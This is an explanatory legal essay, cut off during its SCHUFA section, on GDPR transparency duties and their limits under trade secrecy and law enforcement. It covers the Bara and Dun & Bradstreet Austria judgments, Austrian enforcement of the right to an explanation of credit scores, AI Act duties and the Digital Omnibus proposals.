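# Transparency in personal data processing and its limits under trade secrecy and law enforcement

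## Who needs information about data processing, and when it may be withheld

Transparency in personal data processing means that people can find out who holds data about them, what those organisations do with it and what the consequences are. It is a legal duty in the European Union. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) traces this duty partly to Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which provides for fair processing, a right of access and control by an independent authority. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which has applied since May 2018, sets out the detailed rules, but companies may withhold trade secrets, and states may pass laws that let tax offices, police forces and other bodies withhold information about some of what they do.

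Under the GDPR, the data subject is the person the data are about, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and the supervisory authority is the independent public body that enforces the law.

### What a refused applicant, a bank and a regulator need to know

Suppose a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website and the bank's software rejects her application. The software counted against her an unpaid debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. The bank bought the record from an outside database.

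Someone whose bank rejects her application because of an incorrect record can correct the error only if she learns that the bank holds the record, where it came from, and that it affected the decision. A message that her application "did not meet our criteria" gives her none of this information. She may well conclude that her income was too low and not look into it further.

The bank's staff need to know much more than the applicant does, including which data go into the decision, how the software matches records to applicants and how often the matching fails. If the bank rents the software and none of its staff can answer those questions, the employee who handles the applicant's complaint can do little except run the program again and report the same result.

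A supervisory authority has to look beyond one customer's file, because her complaint about a mix-up at a bank does not show whether it happened once or ten thousand times. To find out, inspectors need the matching rules, the test results and the records of other applicants, which the bank could not give her without exposing those people. Inspectors may also need the source code, which is of little use to her. A bank that refuses to publish its formula can therefore still explain a decision to a customer, but that explanation does not replace an inspection.

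Still, what the regulator learns can depend on what the applicant knows. *Lawfulness, fairness and transparency*, guidance from the EU research project PANELFIT, describes data subjects as the main guardians of their own rights and notes that complaints often prompt the authorities to act. If the applicant never hears of the false debt, she can't complain about it, and the authority has no particular reason to examine the bank's files.

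### Bara: why fairness depends on notice

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, held in *Bara and Others* (2015) that fair processing of personal data requires informing the people concerned. The applicants were self-employed, and Romania's tax agency had passed their declared income to the health insurance fund, which used the figures to demand unpaid contributions. Neither body had told the applicants about the transfer.

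Romania's government argued that a 2006 health reform law required the transfer. That law did oblige public bodies to send the fund the data it needed to establish that a person was insured, but income was not among those data, since Romanian law also treated people without taxable income as insured. And the law set out only the principle of a transfer. The list of data and the practical arrangements were in a protocol that the two agencies signed in 2007 and never officially published. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, then in force, allowed states to restrict the duty to inform for the sake of taxation or public budgets, but only through legislative measures, and an unpublished agreement between two agencies did not qualify.

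The court found that both bodies had failed to inform the applicants. The tax agency, which had collected the data from the applicants, should have told them who would receive it. The fund, which had obtained the data from the agency, should have told them what categories of data it was using and for what purposes. In its press summary, *Judgment in Case C-201/14* (2015), the court stressed that people must be told of such a transfer beforehand.

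The court reasoned that notice affects whether people can exercise their rights to see their data, correct them and object to their use. Commentators have put this more strongly. Ursic (2019), in *Uncontrollable*, a doctoral thesis on data subject rights, quotes the court as calling the right to information "the precondition for other rights". Those words are not in the judgment, where the court describes notice as "all the more important" because it affects the other rights. Kotula (2015), a European Commission lawyer writing in a personal capacity, also reads the court as holding that people could not have exercised their rights without the information.

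Anyone may ask any organisation whether it holds data about them, even if they have not received a notice. Ursic's own example is Max Schrems, the Austrian who took Facebook to court over its data practices after using his right of access. Schrems first learned about those practices from a Facebook lawyer's lecture while he was studying in the United States. A person can therefore manage without notice, given luck and persistence, but most people will not think to question an organisation they have no reason to suspect. The Romanian applicants went to court only after the fund had sent its demands. That is enough to support the court's reasoning, which does not need the stronger claim that the other rights are useless without notice.

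### What the controller owes the person

The 1995 directive mentioned transparency only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law's articles. Article 5 of the GDPR makes it a principle alongside lawfulness and fairness. Under Article 12, a controller must give information concisely, in clear and plain language, and generally free of charge. *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017), issued by the EU's national regulators through the Article 29 Working Party, adds that people should be able to foresee the scope and consequences of the processing, and should not be surprised later by how their data is used. For complex or unexpected processing, the regulators want controllers to spell out the most important consequences separately, because the required list of facts may not convey them.

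The content depends on how the controller came by the data.

| Provision | Occasion | What the person receives |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The controller collects data from the person | At that moment: the controller's identity, its purposes and legal basis, any recipients, the storage period and the person's rights |
| Article 14 | The data come from another source | Much the same, plus the categories of data and their source, within a month at most, and sooner if the controller contacts the person or passes the data on |
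| Article 15 | The person asks | Confirmation that the controller holds data, a copy of them, and their purposes, recipients and source |

Under Article 14, the refused applicant should have been told about the bought-in debt record. She can use Article 15, the right of access, herself, and it also helps her find out who else received the record. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that a person who asks for the actual recipients of her data is generally entitled to their names, not just a phrase such as "business partners".

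The GDPR imposes extra duties on controllers that use automated individual decision-making. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the outcome. Articles 13, 14 and 15 also require the controller to disclose the existence of such decisions, their significance and likely consequences, and "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase that courts have since interpreted.

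People may not read all this information. Ursic acknowledges that the long list of facts burdens them with lengthy and confusing policies, though it also gives them detail they could not get otherwise. Hoofnagle and colleagues call the many notices emailed to people in May 2018 inane. They think the real change happened inside organisations, which had to examine what data they held and whether they could rely on their suppliers. If they are right, these internal duties deserve at least as much attention as the privacy policy.

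### What the controller must know, and what the authority may see

Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for compliance and requires it to be able to demonstrate that compliance. One of the main documents for doing so is the written record of processing required by Article 30, which covers the purposes, the categories of people and data, the recipients and, where possible, the time limits for erasure. Organisations with fewer than 250 staff are exempt only if their processing is occasional, carries little risk and involves no sensitive data such as health or criminal records. A bank of any size would have to keep the record.

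Article 35 requires a more thorough review, called an impact assessment, before a controller starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk. An assessment is always required for systematic automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similar effects. It must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks to people and list the measures against them. The bank should have considered at this stage what happens when two applicants share a name.

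A controller that buys in its technology depends on the supplier to explain how it works. If the supplier is a processor, meaning a firm that handles data on the controller's behalf, Article 28 requires a contract that obliges it to provide all information needed to show compliance and to submit to audits. But a credit agency that decides what data to gather and how to score people is itself a controller, so Article 28 does not give its client bank these rights. The bank may then have to answer for a score without being able to examine how it was calculated.

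Supervisory authorities face fewer obstacles. Article 58 empowers them to order a controller to provide any information they require, carry out audits, and access all personal data and other information necessary for their tasks. Subject to procedural law, they may also enter premises and examine equipment. The controller must show them its Article 30 record on request. In return, Article 54 binds the authority's members and staff to professional secrecy about confidential information, both during and after their term of office.

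Hoofnagle and colleagues expect the records that companies must keep to matter most in enforcement, because those records will supply the proof of a violation. This works if the controller documents its processing honestly. A controller that keeps no records violates Articles 5 and 30, but inspectors then have to reconstruct the processing from the system.

### Parallel duties in the AI Act

If the bank's software counts as artificial intelligence, a second EU law, the AI Act of 2024, also applies. It places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, including software used to assess creditworthiness, sort job applicants or assist in certain kinds of police work. The act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

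Under Article 13 of the AI Act, a provider must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations and the human oversight it needs. These duties apply directly to the supplier of the bank's software, whether or not it is a processor under the GDPR.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person who is significantly affected by a decision, and who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, may ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that a human made based on the system's output, which Article 22 of the GDPR might miss because it refers to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide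 such an explanation.

Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. To get source code, an authority must make a reasoned request, must need the code to assess whether the system conforms to the Act, and must first have exhausted tests and audits based on the data and documents, or found them insufficient. Confidentiality duties cover whatever the authority obtains.

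These duties will apply later than planned. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved an amendment that, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026), simplifies compliance while keeping the law's main provisions. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reported that the amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and the later one to AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 13 is among the postponed duties. Articles 74 and 86 are in a different chapter of the Act, and a bank customer who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 should expect a dispute about whether the right applies yet.

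### Lawful grounds for withholding

How much a controller may withhold depends first on where it got the data. If it collects the data from the person, Article 13 of the GDPR makes one exception, for information the person already has. If it gets the data elsewhere, Article 14(5) makes four. The controller need not inform the person if they already have the information; if informing them is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the purpose of the processing; if a law expressly provides for the acquisition or disclosure of the data and protects the person's interests; or if a legal duty of professional secrecy covers the data.

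Each of these exceptions is narrower than it sounds. A controller that claims impossibility or disproportionate effort must still protect people's interests otherwise, for instance by publishing the information. The exception for processing that a law provides for replaced an earlier one that did not apply in *Bara*, because the Romanian statute did not cover the income data. The secrecy exception requires an obligation of secrecy under EU or national law, such as a doctor's, so the bank could not rely on a confidentiality agreement with its database supplier. Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 mentions trade secrets.

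Under Article 15(4) of the GDPR, the right to a copy of one's data must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. In the loan case, one of those others is the namesake with the debt, whose address the bank should not reveal. By its wording, this limit applies only to the copy, not to the rest of Article 15, which includes the information about the logic involved. Recital 63 applies the limit to the right of access generally and lists trade secrets and software copyright among the protected interests, but adds that these considerations should not result in a refusal to provide all information. Recitals are not binding as articles are, though the CJEU sometimes relies on them. A controller with a good claim to secrecy may therefore withhold some information but may not refuse to answer.

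Article 23 works differently, because it addresses legislatures. A controller cannot invoke it on its own initiative. It allows EU or national law to restrict the rights in Articles 12 to 22, along with the matching parts of Article 5, for listed aims that include national security, the prosecution of crime, taxation, social security, the rights of others and the enforcement of civil claims. Any such law must pass three tests:

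1. It respects the essence of the fundamental right. A law that abolished access to a whole class of files for ever, with no substitute, would probably fail here, however useful it was.
2. It is necessary. If a delay or a partial answer would serve the aim, a blanket refusal goes too far.
3. It is proportionate, so that the gain justifies what people lose.

The law must also contain specific provisions, where relevant, on the categories of data, the scope of the restriction, the safeguards against abuse and the risks to people. These include people's right to be told about the restriction, unless telling them would defeat its purpose.

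EU money-laundering law forbids a bank that has reported a suspicious transaction to tell the customer, since a warned customer could move the money. This is a form of the evasion argument, which holds that disclosing how a system detects wrongdoing would help people avoid detection. The argument is strong for a pending report about a named customer but weaker for the general fact that banks monitor transactions, which anyone can read in the legislation. Police forces mostly fall outside the GDPR and under a separate Law Enforcement Directive, which has its own exceptions.

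### Trade secrets, and from whom a company may keep them

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information must meet three conditions to be a trade secret. It must be secret, meaning that people in the relevant line of business do not generally know it or have ready access to it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

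A bank's scoring formula could qualify as a trade secret if competitors do not know it and would gain from it, and if the bank restricts access to it. An applicant's income figure is unlikely to qualify, since she supplied it. The categories of data the bank uses about her are also unlikely to qualify, since Article 14 of the GDPR obliges the bank to disclose them. A company does not show that any particular item qualifies by marking the entire file as confidential.

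Information that qualifies as a trade secret cannot always be withheld. Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, access to personal data should not harm trade secrets, but under Recital 35 of the Trade Secrets Directive, protecting trade secrets should not affect people's rights to see and correct their data. These recitals give neither interest general precedence, so the two have to be weighed case by case.

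The public has the weakest claim to information about data processing. The GDPR gives outsiders no right to inspect a controller's records and does not require the controller to publish its impact assessments. A journalist who wants to see how a scoring system works must turn to laws on access to public documents, which generally cover public bodies but not private banks.

A controller needs a ground such as Article 15(4) to withhold information from the person whose data it processes, and it may withhold only what that ground covers. The bank might keep the weights in its formula secret, but it would struggle to justify withholding the debt record, which she needs and which reveals nothing about the formula.

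Companies cannot withhold information from the supervisory authority on grounds of trade secrecy. Article 58 of the GDPR contains no exception for it, and the authority's staff have a duty of secrecy to make full disclosure safe. The GDPR lets member states adjust inspectors' powers over professions with legal secrecy duties, such as doctors and lawyers, and exempts courts acting in their judicial capacity from supervision, but neither provision covers a scoring company.

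In closed review, an authority or a court inspects withheld material without showing it to the other side. This protects the secret while letting someone competent assess the system, but it puts the complainant at a disadvantage. Although the authority must tell her the progress and outcome of her complaint, she cannot check its reasoning against material she has not seen, and an inspector who does not know her life may miss a detail she would have noticed immediately.

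### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The Commission wants to loosen some of these duties through COM(2025) 837, dated 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The AI Act amendment in the same package is already law, but the part on the GDPR is still under negotiation. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that backers of the Digital Omnibus promise savings of five billion euros by 2029.

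Three of the Commission's proposed changes affect transparency. The first would amend Article 12 to let a controller refuse or charge for an access request when the person uses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, summarises this as flexibility on abusive requests. The second would excuse some controllers from giving notice under Article 13 if they have a simple, limited relationship with the person, who can be presumed to know the essentials already. This exemption would not apply to automated decisions or high-risk processing. The third would rewrite Article 22, currently a right not to be subject to automated decisions, as a list of conditions under which they are allowed.

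The proposed change to Article 12 is the most contentious one for access rights. Companies complain that people use access requests to gather evidence for lawsuits at the company's expense. But in 2023 the CJEU held that a person need not give any reason for a request, in a case where a German patient wanted his dental records to pursue the dentist for errors. Someone pursuing a wage claim or challenging a refused loan often has no other way to get the evidence. Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports a study by the European Trade Union Institute which concludes that the proposal weakens employees' data rights, and that the Commission made it without a full impact assessment.

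Member states have already cut the plan back. The first sign was the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft of 20 February. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of several changes, including those to the structure of Article 22 and to the definition of personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had settled their negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* confirms that this position keeps the existing definition of personal data. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) nonetheless sums up the position as protecting business secrets, weakening data protection and releasing personal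 data for AI training.

Parliament is also divided over the package. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and online privacy parts, according to *Ranking*, a tally by noyb, the privacy organisation that Schrems founded. Until the two institutions agree on a single text, Articles 12 to 15 and Article 22 continue to apply unchanged.

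## Explaining an Austrian credit score without publishing the formula

The GDPR requires companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but it does not define the phrase. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU interpreted the phrase and set out what a company must do if it considers the information a trade secret. The case began with a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

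### A good score and a refused contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, whom the court calls CK, because an automated assessment rated her as a poor credit risk. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency then trading as Bisnode. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain how it had reached its result. The agency appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK anything more.

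The agency had given her only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score was very good, which made no sense because the operator had turned her down based on the agency's assessment. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the Vienna administrative court that later took over the case, thought it highly likely that the agency had given her false information.

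On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court gave the agency two weeks to provide meaningful information or adequately explain why it could not. The order became final and the agency sent nothing further. CK asked the City of Vienna, which enforces such orders, to act. In January 2020 the city refused because it considered that the agency had already told her enough. The Vienna court held that an enforcement office has no power to question a final judgment, and that the court itself now had to draw up the enforcement order.

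The 2019 order turned out to be difficult to enforce because it more or less repeated the words of the GDPR. Under Austrian law, an enforcement order must leave no doubt about what the debtor has to do, because the debtor pays a daily penalty until it complies. The Vienna court therefore appointed a university professor to work out what the agency had to hand over.

### What the expert asked for

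In a report of February 2022, the expert concluded that the agency had to disclose at least four things:

1. the data about CK that it had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
2. the mathematical formula behind the score
3. the value it had given her for each factor
4. the exact intervals within which different data earn the same value

The last item matters because a scoring system may sort people into bands, giving everyone aged 30 to 39, for example, the same number. The expert wanted the neighbouring bands as well, so that CK could see where her number would have gone up or down. The formula also had to produce the score the agency had actually calculated for her and make the conclusion about her creditworthiness plausible.

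The agency had already given CK one dubious account and could give her another, so the expert added a way to check. The agency would list the scores it had calculated with the same method in the six months before and after CK's, at least 100 in total, and say who had ordered each one. It would then document all of them in the same way as hers, or at least 25 chosen by the court. It would have to explain every score that did not fit the stated formula, and if doubts remained, an expert would get access to its systems. The comparison cases could not be anonymous, so CK would be shown other people's credit data.

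The Verwaltungsgericht Wien found the expert's demands persuasive. It reasoned that if people could not check an explanation, the right to one would be empty, because any company could lawfully send them something untrue. It also saw that trade secrecy could defeat the right entirely. Austria's Supreme Court treats the algorithm used in profiling as a trade secret, and according to the Vienna court, companies already routinely cited secrecy to give minimal answers to such requests or none at all. In February 2022 the Vienna court sent the CJEU six questions. The CJEU paused the case until it had ruled in a German dispute about the agency SCHUFA, where it held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. The Vienna court kept its questions because that judgment had not answered them.

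### What "logic involved" means

The CJEU began by comparing how different language versions of the GDPR express "meaningful information" and "logic". The Dutch text refers to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information and the Spanish to significant information, while the English "meaningful" can also suggest that the reader understands it. The judges treated these senses as complementary. For "logic", they noted that the Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish one a word for principles. They then considered the purpose of the information, which is to help people use their Article 22 rights to give their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. People cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

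The judges concluded that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. Scholars had long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives such a right. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, attribute the intensity of that debate to the right appearing in a recital and not in the articles. The person can now demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" matters in CK's case because an agency that describes a method it did not use breaks the rule, however clearly it writes.

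To meet this standard, a company must enable the person to understand which of her data went into the decision. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, since neither is concise or easy to understand, and the system's complexity is no excuse. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must also show how the company used the data. This is a more demanding reading, but press releases are not binding.

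The judgment leaves open whether a company must ever disclose its formula. The court held that a formula alone is not a sufficient answer, and it quoted the European regulators' guidelines, under which a company does "not necessarily" have to disclose the full algorithm. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), who gave the court a non-binding opinion beforehand in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, argued that the right does not extend to information too technical for a layperson, including algorithms. But he also wanted companies to disclose the criteria they use and how they weight them. The court's answer does not mention weighting. CK would probably need some idea of how heavily her address counted to understand the procedure, but no sentence in the judgment entitles her to the number.

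The court suggested that the Vienna judges could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. The court offered this as an example ("inter alia"), so companies may use other kinds of explanation, and a national court may find a particular counterfactual insufficient.

The judges also explained which parts of Article 15 would help CK with her contradictory scores. Under the general right to see her data, she can check whether the agency has the correct date of birth. That right also covers the profile the operator actually received, because a score that an agency generates about someone is itself personal data. If she asks why that profile differs from the flattering score she was sent, the rules on the logic involved apply, and the agency has to explain how it arrived at the one the operator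 received. So if the Vienna court confirms that there were two different results, "equal weighting" will not be a sufficient explanation.

### An invented scorecard

The following scorecard, which is invented and far simpler than a real one, shows what each kind of disclosure reveals. An agency awards an applicant 12 points for her address, 15 for her age and 20 for her payment record, the maximum for that factor. Her total is 47, below the pass mark of 50, so she fails. An address in the next band up is worth 18 points, which would have raised her total to 53.

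| What the agency discloses | What the applicant learns | What a competitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| The formula: address points plus age points plus payment points, with a pass mark of 50 | Three things count, but she cannot tell how she did on any of them | The factors and the pass mark, but no points |
| A counterfactual: "With an address in the next band up, you would have passed" | Her address alone made the difference between failing and passing | Address counts, and one band can tip a decision |
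| The full weights: every band of every factor, with its points | She scored 12, 15 and 20, and the better address earns 18 | The whole scorecard, ready to copy |

The counterfactual gives the applicant the most useful information relative to how much it reveals about the agency's formula. If the agency has an old address on file, she can have it corrected and will pass. If the address is right, she can ask why her street should count against her when her payment record is perfect. A competitor learns only that a better address would have added enough points to lift one unknown total over the pass mark, which is little help in building a scorecard.

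Still, an agency can choose which counterfactual to give. Suppose the next age band is worth 19 points. The applicant would then also have passed if she had been older, with a score of 12 + 19 + 20 = 51. An agency that mentions only her address would be telling the truth but omitting a fact that might support a discrimination complaint. The court also requires that she be able to understand which of her data went into the decision. This partly solves the problem, because the agency must at least tell her that it used her age.

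The example also shows why "equal weighting" explains so little. This agency adds up the three numbers without multiplying any of them, so it could truthfully say that it weights them equally, but she would still not know why she had failed.

A compromise is to tell the customer her own points for each factor and the pass mark, but not the points for other bands. Agencies could fairly object that customers can pool these answers. If the scorecard had five bands for address, six for age and four for payment record, six well-chosen customers could together reveal all of it. Reconstructing a model with hundreds of interacting factors would be much harder. How much a partial disclosure reveals therefore depends on the model, which is a good reason to decide case by case.

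### Whether people understand the explanations

The court's test depends on the person understanding what she receives. The evidence on whether people understand such explanations is thin and discouraging. State and colleagues showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision. Some used numbers to show how much each factor had pushed the decision one way or the other. Others were contrastive, meaning they described similar cases with a different result. Nine experts completed the questionnaire and six gave interviews. They found the explanations hard to understand and short on information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The experts thought that how well an explanation complied depended largely on whether it would let people exercise their rights.

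The group was small, and none of them took part as a refused applicant. Lawyers may notice gaps that wouldn't trouble someone who just wants to know what went wrong. But if specialists in law and AI struggle with an explanation, most customers probably will too. A sentence like the one in the invented example is much simpler than the charts computer scientists usually produce, but the study cannot show whether applicants would do better with it.

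Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that technical explanations often leave consumers with nothing they can use. He separates counterfactuals from actionable recourse. A counterfactual might tell a borrower that she would have got the loan at 50 or younger, which she can't act on, while recourse might tell her to cancel some credit cards. He finds even recourse insufficient because it only describes what the model does, and he wants lenders to justify the decision by legal and social standards as well. For the invented card, he would want the agency to say why living on a cheaper street makes a person with a spotless record a worse risk. It is an open question whether the "principles" in the CJEU's formula include reasons of that kind. Górski relies on legal analysis and his own experience of building such systems, not on tests with borrowers.

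Górski thinks that, for loans, the AI Act's right to an explanation gives way to Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. That article requires lenders that use automated processing to explain the credit assessment clearly and comprehensibly, including its logic and risks. An ordinary phone contract such as CK's would probably fall outside the directive, so people in her position still depend on the GDPR.

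### Handing the secret to a court or authority

Some explanations will include material that a company has good reason to protect. Until 2025 an Austrian company could cite paragraph 4(6) of the national data protection act, which "as a rule" excluded access if it would endanger a business or trade secret. That wording allowed exceptions, but the Verwaltungsgericht Wien doubted that any existed in practice. If every scoring algorithm is a trade secret and every trade secret blocks access, people scored by an algorithm practically never get an explanation.

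The CJEU ruled that courts may not apply such a provision to the logic involved. The GDPR requires the person's right to be weighed against the company's interest in each case, so a member state cannot fix the result in advance. Article 23 permits only necessary and proportionate restrictions, and a rule that nearly always favours the company, regardless of what the applicant needs or how trivial the secret is, prevents that weighing.

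Under the judgment, a company that wants to withhold information must give it to the supervisory authority or court handling the case. The judges called this information "allegedly" protected, so the authority or court can question whether it is a trade secret at all. It then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant will see. It should look first for a way to inform her that does not harm anyone else, and it can't leave her with no information at all. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the expert's 100 comparison scores. The judges took it from an earlier case in which they had let a national court look at personal data before deciding whether the other side could see them.

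In the invented example, the agency would send the authority its whole scorecard. The authority might then give the applicant her own three numbers and the counterfactual, and keep the other bands confidential. It might also decide that disclosing the pass mark would do no harm. If the address bands turned out to follow the ethnic make-up of neighbourhoods, the authority would have reason to go further.

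Within two weeks of the judgment, on 11 March 2025, Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the financial services branch of the Chamber of Commerce, asking it to alert its members. The authority considered paragraph 4(6) contrary to EU law and would apply the judgment immediately. It expected a high standard of explanation. A general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, and the explanation had to address the individual's own case. Companies that claimed a trade secret would have to show the material to the authority where necessary, and companies that broke the rules could be fined. Like the CJEU, the authority said only that companies "could" provide counterfactuals.

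### Who can check the explanation

Closed review lets someone outside the company see the scorecard, but it is less clear whether the review lets anyone confirm that the company has told the truth.

In his proposed answer, Richard de la Tour required the information to be complete enough for the applicant herself to verify its accuracy and see an "objectively verifiable consistency" between the method and the result. The CJEU adopted much of his reasoning but left that requirement out of its answer.

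Suppose the agency in the invented example falsely tells the applicant that she got 16 points for address, 16 for age and 15 for payment record, and that a better address would have earned only one more. Her points still add up to 47, and nothing in her own file contradicts the agency. To catch the lie, she would need to compare her score with that of an applicant who has the same age band and payment record but the better address. That person scored 53, so the better address was really worth six more points. The expert insisted on comparison cases for this reason, and the applicant cannot do the check without seeing other people's credit data.

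An authority has access to the comparison scores and the agency's systems, so in a careful closed review it could test an explanation better than the applicant could. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority should check that the company's account is true, but the CJEU's answer to that group of questions deals only with how much of the secret to reveal. An authority could weigh disclosure against secrecy thoroughly and still pass on a false explanation. The judgment doesn't prevent it from testing the account as well, and the GDPR obliges it to investigate complaints "to the extent appropriate", but that wording lets the authority decide how far to investigate.

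The Verwaltungsgericht Wien thought that excluding the person from such a review was defensible only within very narrow limits, and it pointed to the Trade Secrets Directive as a possible model. In lawsuits over stolen secrets, a judge may restrict confidential documents to a small circle, which must include at least one person from each side and the lawyers, all bound to secrecy. That rule does not cover disputes about access to personal data. But the CJEU accepted that a court may disclose the material to the other party fully or partly, and a national court could perhaps let CK's lawyer or her own expert see the scorecard on similar terms. That would meet much of the Vienna court's concern, though the CJEU did not require it.

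CK's case suggests that the people reviewing these explanations may not know enough to do it. The city's enforcement office accepted an explanation that contradicted the operator's decision, and the Vienna judge needed a professor to establish what the agency had to disclose. The expert's method was simple, since comparing 25 scores with an additive scorecard takes an afternoon with a spreadsheet. A machine-learning model with thousands of inputs would be harder to review, and an authority would have to hire help or build up its own staff. The Datenschutzbehörde (2026) also reported a noticeable rise in complaint cases in 2025, so its staff must divide their attention among more cases.

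The Austrian authority appears to examine the substance of explanations. In a decision published by noyb (2025) about a man's credit score that an energy supplier had used, the authority found that the credit agency had broken the rules. It gave the agency four weeks to provide complete and understandable information, and barred it from scoring the man's ability to pay for automated decisions unless he consented. Another case reached Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof). According to the court's headnote *RS Vwgh 2025/12/17 Ro 2023/04/0029* (2025), a company had added to its explanation during the proceedings and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The authority replied, with reasons, that even the longer explanation fell short. The court refused to treat the case as over on the company's word, because that would have meant deciding first how far the right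 to an explanation extends.

### A right that needs a decision

Credit agencies can also resist by denying that any automated decision took place. In one case, available on the legal database JUSLINE, the company argued that steering a customer towards certain payment methods had done him no serious harm. The Federal Administrative Court suspended that case to wait for the CJEU. In a later case, reported in PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, an agency claimed that it made no automated decisions. The court disagreed because other firms relied heavily on the agency's scores when deciding on contracts.

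The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) has since made it harder for applicants to win this argument. On 11 June 2026 it ruled on a complaint by a man who had asked a credit agency for his data in April 2021. The Federal Administrative Court had established that a mail-order company looked up his score on 14 April 2019. Mail-order companies use such scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score can lead to an automatic refusal. The lower court considered this sufficient to order an explanation, because the score was a decisive factor in how such companies treat customers.

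The agency objected that it should not have to explain a score that might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to a decision. The Supreme Administrative Court agreed on the main point, holding that a person has a right to an explanation only where a specific automated decision had legal or similarly significant effects on them. The mere possibility of such a decision is not enough. The lower court had not established whether anyone had refused the man anything. The judges overturned its ruling, having already rejected the same reasoning in the December 2025 case.

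The Supreme Administrative Court's ruling fits the GDPR's wording fairly well. Article 15 ties the right to information about the logic involved to automated decisions under Article 22, and a company cannot explain how it reached a result if there was no result. The text grants the right "at least" in those cases, which might leave room for more, and in March 2025 the Datenschutzbehörde had described the CJEU's ruling as applying "at any rate" where such a decision exists. The Supreme Administrative Court rejected a right based on the mere possibility of such a decision.

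The ruling would not have been an obstacle for CK, because the operator refused her and told her why. But if an online shop doesn't display "pay by invoice" at the checkout, the customer may not realise that a score removed the option, let alone be able to prove it years later. He can still ask the credit agency for the data it holds on him and the names of the firms that received them, then ask each firm whether it made an automated decision about him. The mail-order company looked up the score two years before the man made his request, and by June 2026 more than seven years had passed. Unless the company has kept a record of what it offered him that day, he may never learn whether it made such a decision.

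## SCHUFA's move from secret weights to a published points table

Four months after Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that people can demand an explanation only of a specific decision, Germany's highest civil court faced the same question about SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA collects data on loans, bank accounts, credit cards and unpaid bills, and sells scores that estimate how likely people are to pay. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, stresses that it is a private company, not a public authority, although its files cover more than 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany. Most of them encounter their score when they open a current account or sign a phone contract.

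For years SCHUFA kept the weights in its formula secret, and the courts allowed this. In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score that customers can add up themselves.

### The formula that the Federal Court protected in 2014

In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) ruled on a claim by a woman who wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her scores. She had lost financing for a car, at least at first, because SCHUFA had supplied incorrect information about her. SCHUFA afterwards sent her a credit report and several overviews of her data.

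The court (case VI ZR 156/13) held that the plaintiff could find out which data SCHUFA stored about her and which of them had gone into the scores. She had no right to the formula or its general components, among which the court counted the statistical values, the weight of each element and the groups of people with similar records to whom SCHUFA compared her. The legislature had wanted to protect these as business secrets, and the judges considered the procedure transparent enough if she could see which facts about her it used.

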